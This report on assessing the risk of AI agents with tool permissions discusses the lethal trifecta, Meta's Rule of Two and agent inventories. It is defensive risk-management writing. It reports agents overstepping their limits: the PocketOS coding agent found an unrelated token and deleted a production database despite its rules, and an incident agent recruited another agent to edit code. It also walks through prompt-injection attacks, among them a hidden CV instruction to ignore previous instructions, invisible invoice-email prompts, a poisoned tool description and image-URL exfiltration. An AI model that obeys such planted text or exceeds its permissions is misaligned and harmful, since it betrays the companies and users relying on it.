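# Assessing the residual risk of AI agents with tool permissions

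## Agents, tool permissions and residual risk

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. Companies use agents to process invoices, sort support tickets, repair code and handle the paperwork when a production system fails. To do this work, an agent needs tool permissions, which authorize it to perform specific operations on specific resources, such as sending email or reading a ledger. These permissions make the agent useful, but they also determine how much damage a bad action can do. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has put safeguards in place, given how well those safeguards actually work. Someone has to estimate that risk, and someone with the authority to accept or refuse it has to decide.

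The number of tools available to agents has grown quickly, and a rising share of them take actions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and applications.

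### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. A layer of ordinary software around it, the harness, turns that text into actions. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, the user's task and a list of tools with a description of each. The model replies with a structured request, such as a purchase-order lookup with the order number filled in. The harness runs the lookup, presenting a credential (a password, key or access token) to the system that holds the orders. It adds the result to the text the model already has. The model uses this longer text to produce its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

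The system that handles an agent's request receives a credential but usually no description of the task behind the request. Surapani and colleagues therefore separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether policy and the user's delegation permit this particular action. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for the action it requests. Security engineers have long known a version of this as the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary with broad powers uses them for someone who has no right to the result.

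OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes an invoice agent that finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing will stall without the service, so the agent tries to renew it. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount under the payment limit, so the renewal could pass every technical check. But renewing means signing a contract, which has legal consequences, and nobody gave the agent that job. OpenAI says an employee would recognise a new commitment and ask a manager, while conventional software would stop because its rules do not cover the case. An agent may infer that the renewal serves its task and go ahead.

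The comparison slightly overstates the judgment of employees, who also renew things they shouldn't, but it identifies the problem correctly. No component malfunctioned, and a more careful credential check would not have prevented the renewal. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task and require independent approval for any new commitment, so that routine invoices go through and the renewal waits for a person.

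### Prompt injection, and harm with no attacker

The agent in the renewal case went wrong on its own, but an outsider can also make an agent go wrong deliberately. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model reads the text, which the recruiter never sees, and the candidate gets the interview.

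The comparison in David C's title explains why this is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attack on databases, someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that with queries that keep commands and data apart, so the database doesn't run data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the instructions, the CV and the hidden text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can train models to favour the user's instructions, mark outside content as data, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures all make a successful attack less likely, but none of them rules it out. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), deputy security chief of the AI company Anthropic, reports that attack success rates keep falling but have not reached zero.

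A rigged CV wastes an hour of the recruiter's time, but an agent with more powerful tools can do more harm. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to whatever the agent can call. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing messages built to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that another firm, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October 2026. The emails contained fake invoices for around $88,000 and invisible instructions for any AI agent reading them, and they typically went to financial controllers. An invoice agent like OpenAI's would be an obvious target for such emails.

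Defences against injection do little to prevent failures that happen without an attacker. An agent can misread a credit note as a bill. It might also submit the same payment several times if the payment system is slow to confirm. OpenAI lists runaway execution among the failures to test for, because repeated actions can run up costs, disrupt services and spread an error through other systems.

An agent can also overreach, as in a real case Clinton describes. Anthropic had built an agent to help with outages and security incidents. It had read-only access to production logs, access to the company's Slack, and the ability to draft a document after an incident. In November 2025 staff moved the agent to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause in the logs before any human arrived. In its recorded reasoning, it noted that its assigned work was done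 and then considered fixing the fault. It had no permission to edit code, so it messaged another agent that had permission and asked for a fix. A person reviewed the change before it reached production, and by Clinton's account the worst possible outcome was a stray log line in a code submission.

This incident fits poorly with Clinton's own screening advice that an agent carries almost no agent-specific risk if it reads no untrusted content (anything an outsider could have written or altered). The agent read only internal logs and internal chat, so it was well protected from injection, but it still did something its builders had not planned. The episode was harmless because the agent could do only a narrow set of things and a human reviewed its work at the end. The absence of attackers therefore reduces concern about injection, but the other risks still need to be assessed.

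### The vocabulary of enterprise risk

Companies had terms for this kind of judgement long before they had AI agents. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts the definition of risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". It draws on COSO, a committee that publishes widely used guidance on corporate risk, for several narrower terms.

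Inherent risk is the risk before anyone has acted to change it. For the invoice agent, it is the risk with all permissions granted and no approvals, payment limits or monitoring. This is partly a thought experiment, since hardly any company runs a system with no protection, and for that reason Quinn and colleagues mostly prefer the term "current risk". Residual risk is what remains after management has acted. Quinn and colleagues distinguish the actual residual risk from the target, the amount management would like to be left with, and the two can differ considerably.

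An assessor measures either one by estimating how likely an event is and how much loss it would cause. NIST calls this combination exposure. When both estimates are numbers, exposure is the probability multiplied by the loss.

Whether a given exposure is tolerable depends on limits that senior managers set in advance. Risk appetite is the broad amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its goals. Risk tolerance is the limit for one activity, measurable where possible. Quinn and colleagues give the example of an email service. The appetite statement is that email should be available for the large majority of the day, which is too imprecise for an engineer to check. The tolerance statement sets a limit that an engineer can check, with no interruptions of more than five minutes during core hours.

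A tolerance can also carry a condition. In *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, a companion NIST report, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) imagine a university that accepts the loss or theft of up to 10% of its students' laptops, but only if it bars sensitive data from the laptops. Companies could set similar tolerances for agents. The firm with the invoice agent might tolerate up to $20,000 a year in wrong payments but no unapproved contracts.

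Each risk needs a risk owner, a named person with the authority to accept it and answer for it. That person may delegate the daily work. In a US federal agency, for example, the manager of a system may be responsible for its risks while a more senior official is accountable for them. An agent cannot be a risk owner, even if it helps keep the records. Clinton, whose company uses agents in its own risk department, is firm that only humans with the authority to accept a risk should do so.

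The owner has four possible responses:

- Avoid the risk by not doing the thing that creates it. The company could let the agent prepare payments and never give it the tool that sends them. The price is the lost convenience.
- Reduce it (NIST's word is mitigate) with safeguards that make the event less likely or less costly, such as a payment limit.
- Transfer part of it to another party, commonly an insurer. Insurance may refund a stolen payment, but it will not restore a customer's trust.
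- Accept it, if it falls within tolerance, and keep watching it.

Owners often combine these responses. Prompt injection more or less forces them to, because no product removes it. The company reduces the risk as far as it can, then decides what to do about the rest. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model, which amounts to avoiding the risk. Managers can also revisit the tolerance itself when an exposure will not come down far enough. NIST's companion report allows for this as a negotiation between the people running the system and the managers above them. Changing the tolerance is legitimate if they do it openly, but otherwise it can easily hide an excessive risk.

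### Safeguards that exist and safeguards that work

The arithmetic of residual risk has a weak point, which is the credit an assessor gives to each safeguard. Risk managers call safeguards controls. ERA's *Control*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the definition in the international standard ISO 31000:2018: a control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk. A note to the definition adds that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume. (A revision of the standard was at committee-draft stage in March 2026, according to ISO's *Risk management*.)

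Suppose, with invented figures, that the invoice agent would send ten wrong payments a year without any controls, at $8,000 each. The inherent exposure is $80,000 a year. The company now requires a clerk to approve every payment. If the approval screen shows the payee, bank account and amount beside the original purchase order, the clerk catches nine of the ten wrong payments, and the residual exposure is $8,000. If the screen shows only the name of the payment tool and a button, and the clerk sees it two hundred times a day, the clerk catches two, and the residual exposure is $64,000.

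Both versions appear in the company's records as "human approval before payment". Against a tolerance of $20,000 a year, the first is acceptable, but the second is more than three times the limit. An assessor who only asked whether an approval step existed could not tell them apart. In its guidance, OpenAI similarly asks companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the resource affected and its destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

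So the controls need testing, and Quinn and colleagues want a competent assessor to examine them, try them out and interview the people who operate them. For agents, the useful test follows an attempted attack through to its result. OpenAI describes a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug. Text planted in the code tells the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The agent may well try, but if the repository blocks both changes, nothing harmful reaches production, and the attack has only wasted some time and perhaps produced a bad proposal that a reviewer can reject. Residual risk can be low even when the log is full of such attempts, provided the controls block them every time. A log with no attempts is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems, since it may only mean that nobody has tried yet.

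### The order of an assessment

NIST's general cycle has six steps: establish the context, identify the risks, analyse them, rank them, respond, and monitor and adjust. Quick rules such as the "lethal trifecta" and the "Rule of Two", which flag agents with dangerous combinations of capabilities, can help a company choose which agents to examine first. The fuller assessment of an agent with tool permissions runs roughly as follows.

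1. Map what the agent can reach and do, and the harm that enforced safeguards still leave possible (its effective blast radius).
2. Name the risks as specific events with a cause and a consequence, and rank them.
3. Cut the permissions the task does not need.
4. Add human approval, monitoring and a means of stopping the agent for the permissions that stay.
5. Estimate the risk that remains.
6. Audit the permissions and controls, to find out whether they perform as the estimate assumed.
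7. Put the result to the risk owner, who accepts it, asks for more work or refuses.

The assessor cuts permissions before adding approval and monitoring, because a permission the agent no longer has needs neither. The risk estimate is provisional until an audit has tested its assumptions. If the audit finds problems or the agent changes, the assessor returns to an earlier step. OpenAI tells companies to reassess when an agent gains new tools, data or autonomy, or runs in a new environment. A new model should also prompt reassessment, because Anthropic's incident agent had gained none of the things OpenAI lists when it first asked another agent for a code fix.

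## Rules that flag dangerous combinations of capabilities, and what they miss

The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two are the best-known rules for flagging dangerous combinations of capabilities. Both are yes-or-no tests that anyone with a list of an agent's tools and data sources can apply. Both were designed to address prompt injection, which explains most of what they catch and what they miss.

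### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that become dangerous when one agent has them all:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, by any route that could put an attacker's text or images in front of the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data out.

Willison, a software developer who coined the term prompt injection, was describing one kind of attack, data theft. The agent reads an injected instruction, uses its ordinary access to collect the private data, and sends it to the attacker through its ordinary outbound channel. Each step needs one of the three capabilities, so removing any of them stops the attack.

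People easily overlook the outbound channel because it covers much more than sending messages. Any tool that can make a web request provides one, even if it only loads images. If an agent displays an image from an attacker's server and the image's web address includes a customer's phone number, the attacker can read the number in the server's log. A link has the same effect once the user clicks it. Willison also gives an example of a single tool with all three capabilities, GitHub's connector for agents. It could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could propose code changes in a way that exposed the private code.

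Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this vulnerability between April 2023 and mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed nearly all the cases promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They cannot do this when a customer combines one supplier's email tool with another's database tool, and the Model Context Protocol encourages that kind of mixing.

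### The Agents Rule of Two

An attacker who controls an agent may have no interest in stealing data. The agent could delete records or pay a false invoice, and the trifecta covers neither. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, extends the idea to such actions. Under Meta's rule, an agent "must satisfy no more than two" of three properties within a session, until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably:

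- A: it "can process untrustworthy inputs"
- B: it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data"
- C: it "can change state or communicate externally".

A session is one run of the agent with a single context window, which is the text available to the model. Changing state means altering something, for example by overwriting a file or making a payment. Property B covers more than Willison's "private data" because it includes sensitive systems, such as production settings.

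Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions for Email-Bot to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack can succeed if Email-Bot has all three properties. Meta describes three designs that stop it, each by removing a different property.

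In the BC design, Email-Bot reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam and its instructions never reach the model. The user gets no summaries of other mail, which is most of the mail in most inboxes.

The AC design lets Email-Bot read anything and write to anyone but gives it no access to sensitive data or systems, for instance by running it in a test environment. An injection may succeed without doing any significant harm. This design suits a developer testing the bot but is a poor fit for a working assistant, since a real inbox contains private data.

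The AB design keeps the real inbox and all the incoming mail but restricts sending. Email-Bot can write only to trusted recipients, or must wait for a person to check the draft. The model may still write the damaging message, but the message does not go out. Most users would probably choose this design, because they would only have to check some outgoing mail.

If a job needs all three properties at once, Meta does not permit the agent to operate autonomously and requires at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The developer can also split the job by starting a new session with an empty context window, which removes the untrusted text before the agent gains the remaining property.

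Meta also allows an agent to change configuration within a session if the change still breaks the attacker's path. For example, an agent might begin as AC, browsing the web with no access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate and gain access to those systems. A malicious instruction from the web may still be in its context and may now lead the agent to sensitive data, but the agent can't send the data out. Meta specifies a one-way switch. If the agent regained its ability to communicate while the same text was still in context, the attacker would have every capability the attack needs.

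### The case for a crude rule

Someone who knows an agent's tools can apply either rule in minutes. Neither requires an estimate of how well the model resists injection, which helps because good estimates are scarce. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), studies of defences use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, which makes it hard to apply a figure from one study to a company's own agent.

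Removing a capability works differently from making a model more resistant. An attacker can persuade a model to misuse a tool it has, but persuasion achieves little if the model has neither the tool nor access to a credential for the system. *AgentSecBench* (2026) supports this on a small scale. In tests of two Qwen3 models, it linked the remaining risk to whether the forbidden capability was removed before the model produced its output.

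Willison's best-known argument for such rules is that guardrails, products that try to detect and block malicious instructions, are not reliable enough. Their sellers often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks. Willison argues in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* that in application security even "99% is a failing grade", because a determined attacker will find the 1% that gets through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. Real attempts are not independent, which favours the attacker, who can send wording that worked once to every company with the same filter.

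Willison was answering an article in *The Economist* that urged AI engineers to learn from Victorian builders, who could not rely on the quality of their iron and so built in redundancy and allowed for failures. Willison thinks this approach is wrong for security. Attackers deliberately look for a system's weakest point, so attacks are unlike chance flaws in iron. The approach fits accidental failures much better. If an agent duplicates 1% of payments by mistake, the rate will probably stay near 1%, and a company can budget for it.

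The 99% argument also covers only whether an attack succeeds, not how much harm it does. A filter that lets through one attack in a hundred is a poor defence for an agent that can empty a bank account, but it may be good enough for one that can at worst send a colleague a silly reply. A manager cannot tell from the rules which of these agents the company has.

### When nearly every agent fails

A screening test is useful only if some agents pass it. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents and found the lethal trifecta in 98 of them. A company that screened similar products for the trifecta could expect about one in fifty to pass. The two exceptions were a general assistant and a data-engineering agent, and every agent in the paper's other eight classes had the trifecta.

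The report calls for some caution because its publisher, Adversa, is a security vendor, and alarming numbers are good for its business. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* nevertheless describes the researchers as independent. Neelou and colleagues also define the third capability loosely, as outbound action in one place and as the ability to execute tools in another. Under Willison's narrower definition, an agent that runs calculations in a sealed environment would not complete the trifecta, because it executes tools but cannot send stolen data anywhere.

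The best defense of the rules is that a company should apply them to an agent as configured, not to the product as sold. Neelou and colleagues themselves stress that the two can differ greatly, and recommend scoring every agent both ways. For example, a work assistant may come with web browsing, mailbox access and the ability to send email, and an administrator can turn one of these off on the first day. On this reading, the 98% figure measures how much configuration vendors leave to their customers, and doesn't show that the rules would fail to distinguish between agents once customers had configured them.

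According to Neelou and colleagues, the low-scoring classes of agent score low because they lack a capability, not because they have any defence. If someone later adds the missing tool, the agent becomes riskier.

Neelou and colleagues would first ask two other questions, whether the agent executes tools and whether it does so in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. They report that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in blast radius across their 100 agents. Sandboxing cuts residual risk by a factor of about 2.6, and container- or cloud-level isolation by a factor of about 6. These figures describe the report's own scores, not observed losses, so some of the relationship may come from how the scores were built.

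If nearly every agent can execute tools, as the 98% finding suggests, a yes-or-no question about tools distinguishes very few of them. Presumably the underlying scores are graded, and those grades separate the agents. The sandbox question is more useful as a second filter because it can distinguish between two agents that both have the trifecta. In August 2026, Willison (2026) separately endorsed another researcher's similar advice to run unattended coding agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, with restricted network access and no cloud credentials within reach.

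### The pairs that pass

Willison welcomed Meta's rule for covering state changes, which the trifecta had left out. But in the series *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison objected to Meta's accompanying diagram, which labelled the overlap between untrustworthy input and the ability to change state "safe". Willison argued that this pair can cause harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data, and that making an exception for it would undermine the rule's simplicity.

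Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B may write and communicate, but only with systems that do not matter to the user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". Its researchers also said they meant the rule as a minimum for preventing the worst results of injection, not as sufficient security.

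That answer preserves the rule, but makes it depend on what developers count as "sensitive". For example, an agent might read public comments and reply to them from the company's social media account. The comments are public and the account holds no customer data, so a developer might well record the agent as AC and let it run. A hidden instruction in a comment could then make it publish a libel in the company's name. By Ayzenberg's definition, the account was a sensitive system and the agent had all three properties, but the developer would have had to notice this risk beforehand to classify it correctly.

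The AB pair has a similar weakness. The model misled by the rigged CV did not have to send or change anything, because the recruiter acted on its answer. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" that its rule does not address, but a wrong answer may have serious consequences in hiring, lending or medicine.

### A production database deleted in nine seconds

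An agent with sensitive access and the power to act, but no untrusted input (the BC pair), also passes the Rule of Two. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that changes production systems with as little human intervention as possible. A coding agent has since done serious damage at a small American software company, even though no outsider had written anything it read.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of what followed.

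The agent encountered a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It needed an access token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed the deletion of production data. The agent used the token to send a single request, and nine seconds later the production database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

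The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents.

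Railway confirms the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token had access to everything in the account. The company's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane wrote that Railway offered none. Abdelwahab says that it did, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

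When Crane wrote, no one knew whether the data could be recovered. Railway later recovered it, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and now delays all deletions by 48 hours.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model asked to explain itself will generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. It matters more that the agent deleted the database despite written instructions against destructive commands. Crane says the rules the agent listed match Cursor's documented instructions and the company's own project rules.

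The lethal trifecta does not apply here, because nobody stole any data. The Rule of Two would probably not have flagged the agent. An assessor might have marked it as handling untrusted input, since coding agents often read outside documentation, but the resulting flag would have been right for the wrong reason. The assessor might equally have left out access to production, because the task was in staging and nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do. Both rules depend on the capabilities people believe an agent has, and this agent gained another from a token it found in a file.

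Meta's post acknowledges that the rule does not address agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the practice of giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. A token limited to web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. But a company that relies on the rule alone has no check against losses of this kind. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and a count of incidents without a count of agents gives no rate, but it does show that the PocketOS deletion was not an isolated case. In a widely reported earlier case, from July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025).

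The security writer Bruce Schneier would put more weight on such behaviour than the rules do. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), he considers people hacking AI systems less important than either people using AI to hack or AI systems hacking on their own, without malice. The PocketOS agent used a credential it had come across for a purpose nobody had approved, though it was not breaking into anything in the usual sense.

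### Is the risk near zero without untrusted content?

The deletion directly tests Clinton's screening advice. Clinton puts the agent-specific risk "near zero" when an agent reads no untrusted content, and tells managers to move quickly in such cases.

This is wrong as a general claim. Neither account of the PocketOS deletion mentions any content from an outsider, and the loss was severe. Not all software would have carried this risk, either. A misconfigured script might have deleted the wrong volume, but it would not have searched unrelated files for a token and used it for a new purpose.

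A narrower version of the claim is sound, namely that an agent that reads nothing an outsider could have written is very unlikely to receive an outsider's instructions. Even this depends on judging correctly what outsiders can write. Clinton counted production logs and internal Slack messages as trusted, reasoning that an attacker would need to be an insider or to have taken over an account. Neelou and colleagues disagree about logs, and treat any text that an attacker can get into a log line or an alert as possible input to the agent. Logs often contain text from strangers, such as the username from a failed login or the address of a requested page. An assessor can determine whether a particular agent is exposed in this way by reading a sample of the logs it reads and finding out who can write to them.

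Clinton's guide also asks about the agent's actions, its blast radius and the company's ability to observe it. Accurate answers to those questions would have exposed the danger at PocketOS. Companies should answer them carefully even when they have a good answer about untrusted content. They should also follow the lesson Clinton drew from Anthropic's incident-response agent, which is to limit access and actions rather than rely on what they believe a model currently can't do.

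### Content that outlives the session

Meta's rule applies to one session and treats a fresh context window as a clean start. But many agents now carry notes from one session to the next, so a fresh context window may not be a clean start for them.

Suppose the invoice agent from the previous section works in two sessions. On Monday it can read suppliers' emails and the company's ledger but cannot pay anyone, which makes it AB. One email falsely says that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent saves the new account number in its memory. On Tuesday it can use the ledger and the payment system but not email, which makes it BC. It uses the saved account number and pays the thief. Each session obeyed the rule, but together they had all three properties. Private data can leak the same way if one session saves it to memory and a later session can send it outside the company.

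In a commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher asked whether Meta's "change state" includes the agent's internal state. The researcher guessed it did not, but thought the point would be crucial for agents with a persistent scratch pad. If saving a note counts as changing state, every agent with a writable memory has property C, and many designs that now pass would fail.

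Neelou and colleagues describe the same problem in products already on sale. A poisoned attachment can steer a chatbot's reply the next day, with no visible warning to the user. A shared document in a company's search index can mislead every employee who later asks about its subject. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by the security firm Check Point, which found attackers planting configuration files that agents load and trust across sessions.

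Sometimes the model itself writes the instruction that crosses the boundary. When an agent starts to run out of room in its context window, it summarises the work so far and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. According to Willison's 2026 posts on prompt injection, OpenAI caught some of its models in training deliberately subverting themselves through these summaries, even though no outsider had written anything.

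An agent can also get the missing part of a dangerous combination from another agent, as when Anthropic's incident-response agent got its code fix through a second agent. An assessor who examined either agent alone would have missed what the two could do together.

The best solution is what security engineers call taint tracking. If a session has read untrusted content, the assessor treats everything it writes as untrusted, including notes, files and messages to other agents. This would have caught the invoice fraud, because Tuesday's session would have counted as reading untrusted input and therefore as having all three properties. The drawback is that the untrusted label spreads until, after a few months, it may cover most of an agent's memory, and the rule will again flag nearly everything. Human reviewers can clear some of the material, but this takes work.

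### Trusted sources and closed channels

Email-Bot's BC design depends on mail from friends being safe, but an attacker can take over a friend's account. Meta's internal coding agent has a similar gap because it filters what it reads by author. The name on a file identifies who saved it, and that person may have pasted in text from anywhere.

An attack can arrive through a tool's description, the text that tells a model what the tool does, which people don't usually think of as content. The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025. According to SmarterArticles, the malicious tool offered a random fact of the day and ran alongside a legitimate WhatsApp tool. It later changed its description to include instructions to route WhatsApp conversations to the attacker's phone number. The user never had to approve the malicious tool, because the agent sent the data through the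 WhatsApp tool, which the user had already accepted. An assessor who checked the description on the day of installation would have seen a harmless one.

Restricting an agent to trusted destinations can also fail. Salesforce had blocked its agent's interface from loading images from untrusted sites, which should have closed the outbound channel. Willison (2025) reports that Salesforce's list of trusted sites still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and instructed the agent to display an image from it, with the answer to a question in the image's address. Data about sales leads then appeared in their server's logs. Anthropic designed Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent such leaks, and Willison admired the design, but according to his 2026 posts on exfiltration attacks, a researcher named Ayush Paul found a hole in it too. In both cases an assessor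 would have recorded the outbound channel as closed.

This affects where a company should spend its effort. In June 2026, Neelou and colleagues judged that confirmed attacks in the wild were concentrated in the supply chain, meaning connectors, marketplaces and software packages, while injection attacks on an agent's logic had mostly been demonstrated in laboratories. The balance may be shifting, since in October Sublime Security saw invoice emails with invisible instructions. Still, an approved connector is the sort of source that people record as trusted.

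Clinton's reasoning about Slack provides a partial answer. Compromising an account is harder than sending an email, so restricting an agent to trusted sources does lower the risk. A yes-or-no rule cannot record that reduction, but a fuller assessment can include it if assessors write down what the trust depends on, such as who controls an account or when a domain expires, and check it again later.

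### Approval as a way to pass

Under Meta's rule, human approval can justify an agent that has all three properties, or it can count as removing property C. It counts as removing property C in the Email-Bot design where a person checks each draft, and in another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant that asks for confirmation before making a reservation or paying a deposit. Either way, a company can satisfy the rule by adding an approval step, whether the clerk who approves payments catches nine wrong ones in ten or only two.

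Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. Neelou and colleagues point to a less obvious weakness in agents that run business processes, which is that the agent requesting approval also selects the evidence the approver sees.

Meta's best defence is that its rule requires validation to be "reliable". A strict reading of that word excludes approval that people give without looking. But someone then has to find out how people actually use the approval screen, so the rule is no longer a quick check of capabilities.

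Automated approval has the same problem. Meta is researching oversight agents to do the checking when human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier decides which commands may run, and Anthropic has made it the default on several plans, according to Willison's posts on the lethal trifecta. In a demonstration that Willison discussed in August 2026, the classifier allowed a command that started malware. Claude then noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malware, but the classifier blocked that command. A company that relies on a second model for approval has to estimate how well that model avoids mistakes and resists attacks, which is the estimate the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

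### No frequency, no loss, no owner

Suppose a company has two agents with all three properties. One reads restaurant newsletters, knows what the staff like to eat and books tables for team lunches. The other is the invoice agent. Both fail the test in the same way, but the result does not show how often either agent will go wrong, what that would cost or which manager would be responsible. Without this information, the company cannot compare the risk with a tolerance such as $20,000 a year in wrong payments.

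The PocketOS losses included a Saturday of emergency work at every affected rental firm and a billing mess that Crane expected to take weeks to clear. These losses depended on what was in the database, who relied on it and how long recovery took, and a list of capabilities includes none of that.

Defenders of the rules can reply that frequency is often unknowable when an attacker is involved. A success rate measured against last month's attacks may not predict the rate against next month's. If a manager leaves an unnecessary outbound channel open because of a confident estimate of 1%, the company would have been better off without the estimate. This is a good argument for closing the channel whenever the agent can do its job without it. When the job requires the channel, the company still has to decide whether to run the agent, and the rules give no further help with that decision.

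### Using the rules as a first screen

The rules are most useful for initial screening, when a company needs a fast answer and can tolerate a rough one. The assessor should apply them to each agent as the company has configured it, and should count memory, shared files and tool descriptions as inputs, along with email and web pages. Approval steps should not lower the assessed risk at this stage, since nobody has tested them yet.

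An agent with all three of Meta's properties should not run unattended until the company has removed one of them or completed the full assessment. The easiest fix is often the one Willison recommends, which is to cut off the routes by which data could leave. If the agent's job allows it, the company can do this the same day, without waiting for any estimates.

An agent that passes the screen should still be assessed, but after the agents that fail it. Before postponing an assessment, the assessor should also ask a question that neither rule includes: what is the worst thing this agent could do by mistake, with every credential it can reach, before anyone could stop it? An agent that could delete a production database should be among the first assessed, even if it has never read email from strangers.

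## Mapping what an agent can reach and do

Nobody at PocketOS knew that a token for managing web domains could also delete the production database, so nobody could have identified the worst mistake its coding agent could make. A company can find such risks in advance by mapping the agent, which means recording what it can read, change and send, which credentials it uses, and how much harm could result.

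### Building the inventory

A company has to find its agents before it can map what they can reach and do. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that companies hire employees and set up ordinary services deliberately but have to discover their agents. A register covers the agents whose builders followed the rules, and those are probably not the ones to worry about. Nearly all the practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) first wanted an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. The later audit checks that inventory against what is actually running.

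For each agent, the assessor records:

1. The owner, a named person who answers for the agent. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), most organisations have no clear owner for the identities their agents use. It recommends recording the date the company created the identity and the date of its next review as well.
2. The purpose, in a sentence narrow enough to exclude things. "Handles invoices" might cover renewing a software subscription, but "matches supplier invoices to purchase orders and proposes payment" does not.
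3. The identity, meaning the account or credential the agent presents to other systems.
4. The tools, including general-purpose ones such as a web browser or a command line.
5. The operations within each tool. Searching support tickets carries a different risk from changing them or administering the ticket system, though one connector may do all three. OpenAI warns that a connector that can only read today may gain a write operation in an update.
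6. The resources each operation works on, such as particular mailboxes or folders, and any files and stored credentials within the agent's reach.
7. The destinations its output can go to, including other agents.
8. The inputs that can influence it, and who can write them.
9. Whether anyone can undo each effect, and how long they have to do it.

An agent with a general-purpose tool may be able to do more than its tool list suggests. Clinton notes that an agent could delete a production resource through an engineer's browser or cloud command line, even if its configuration includes no deletion tool. For such an agent, the assessor should start with the credentials and network connections it can reach and ask what a person could do with them.

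People tend to record inputs too narrowly. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two diagrams, one tracing authority from the person who delegates a task to the system that carries it out, and one tracing information from its origin to wherever it can end up. A mailbox belongs in both, because the agent has authority to read it and strangers can put instructions in it. An assessor who drew only the authority diagram would record "may read supplier email" as a modest permission and overlook that it lets every supplier send the agent instructions.

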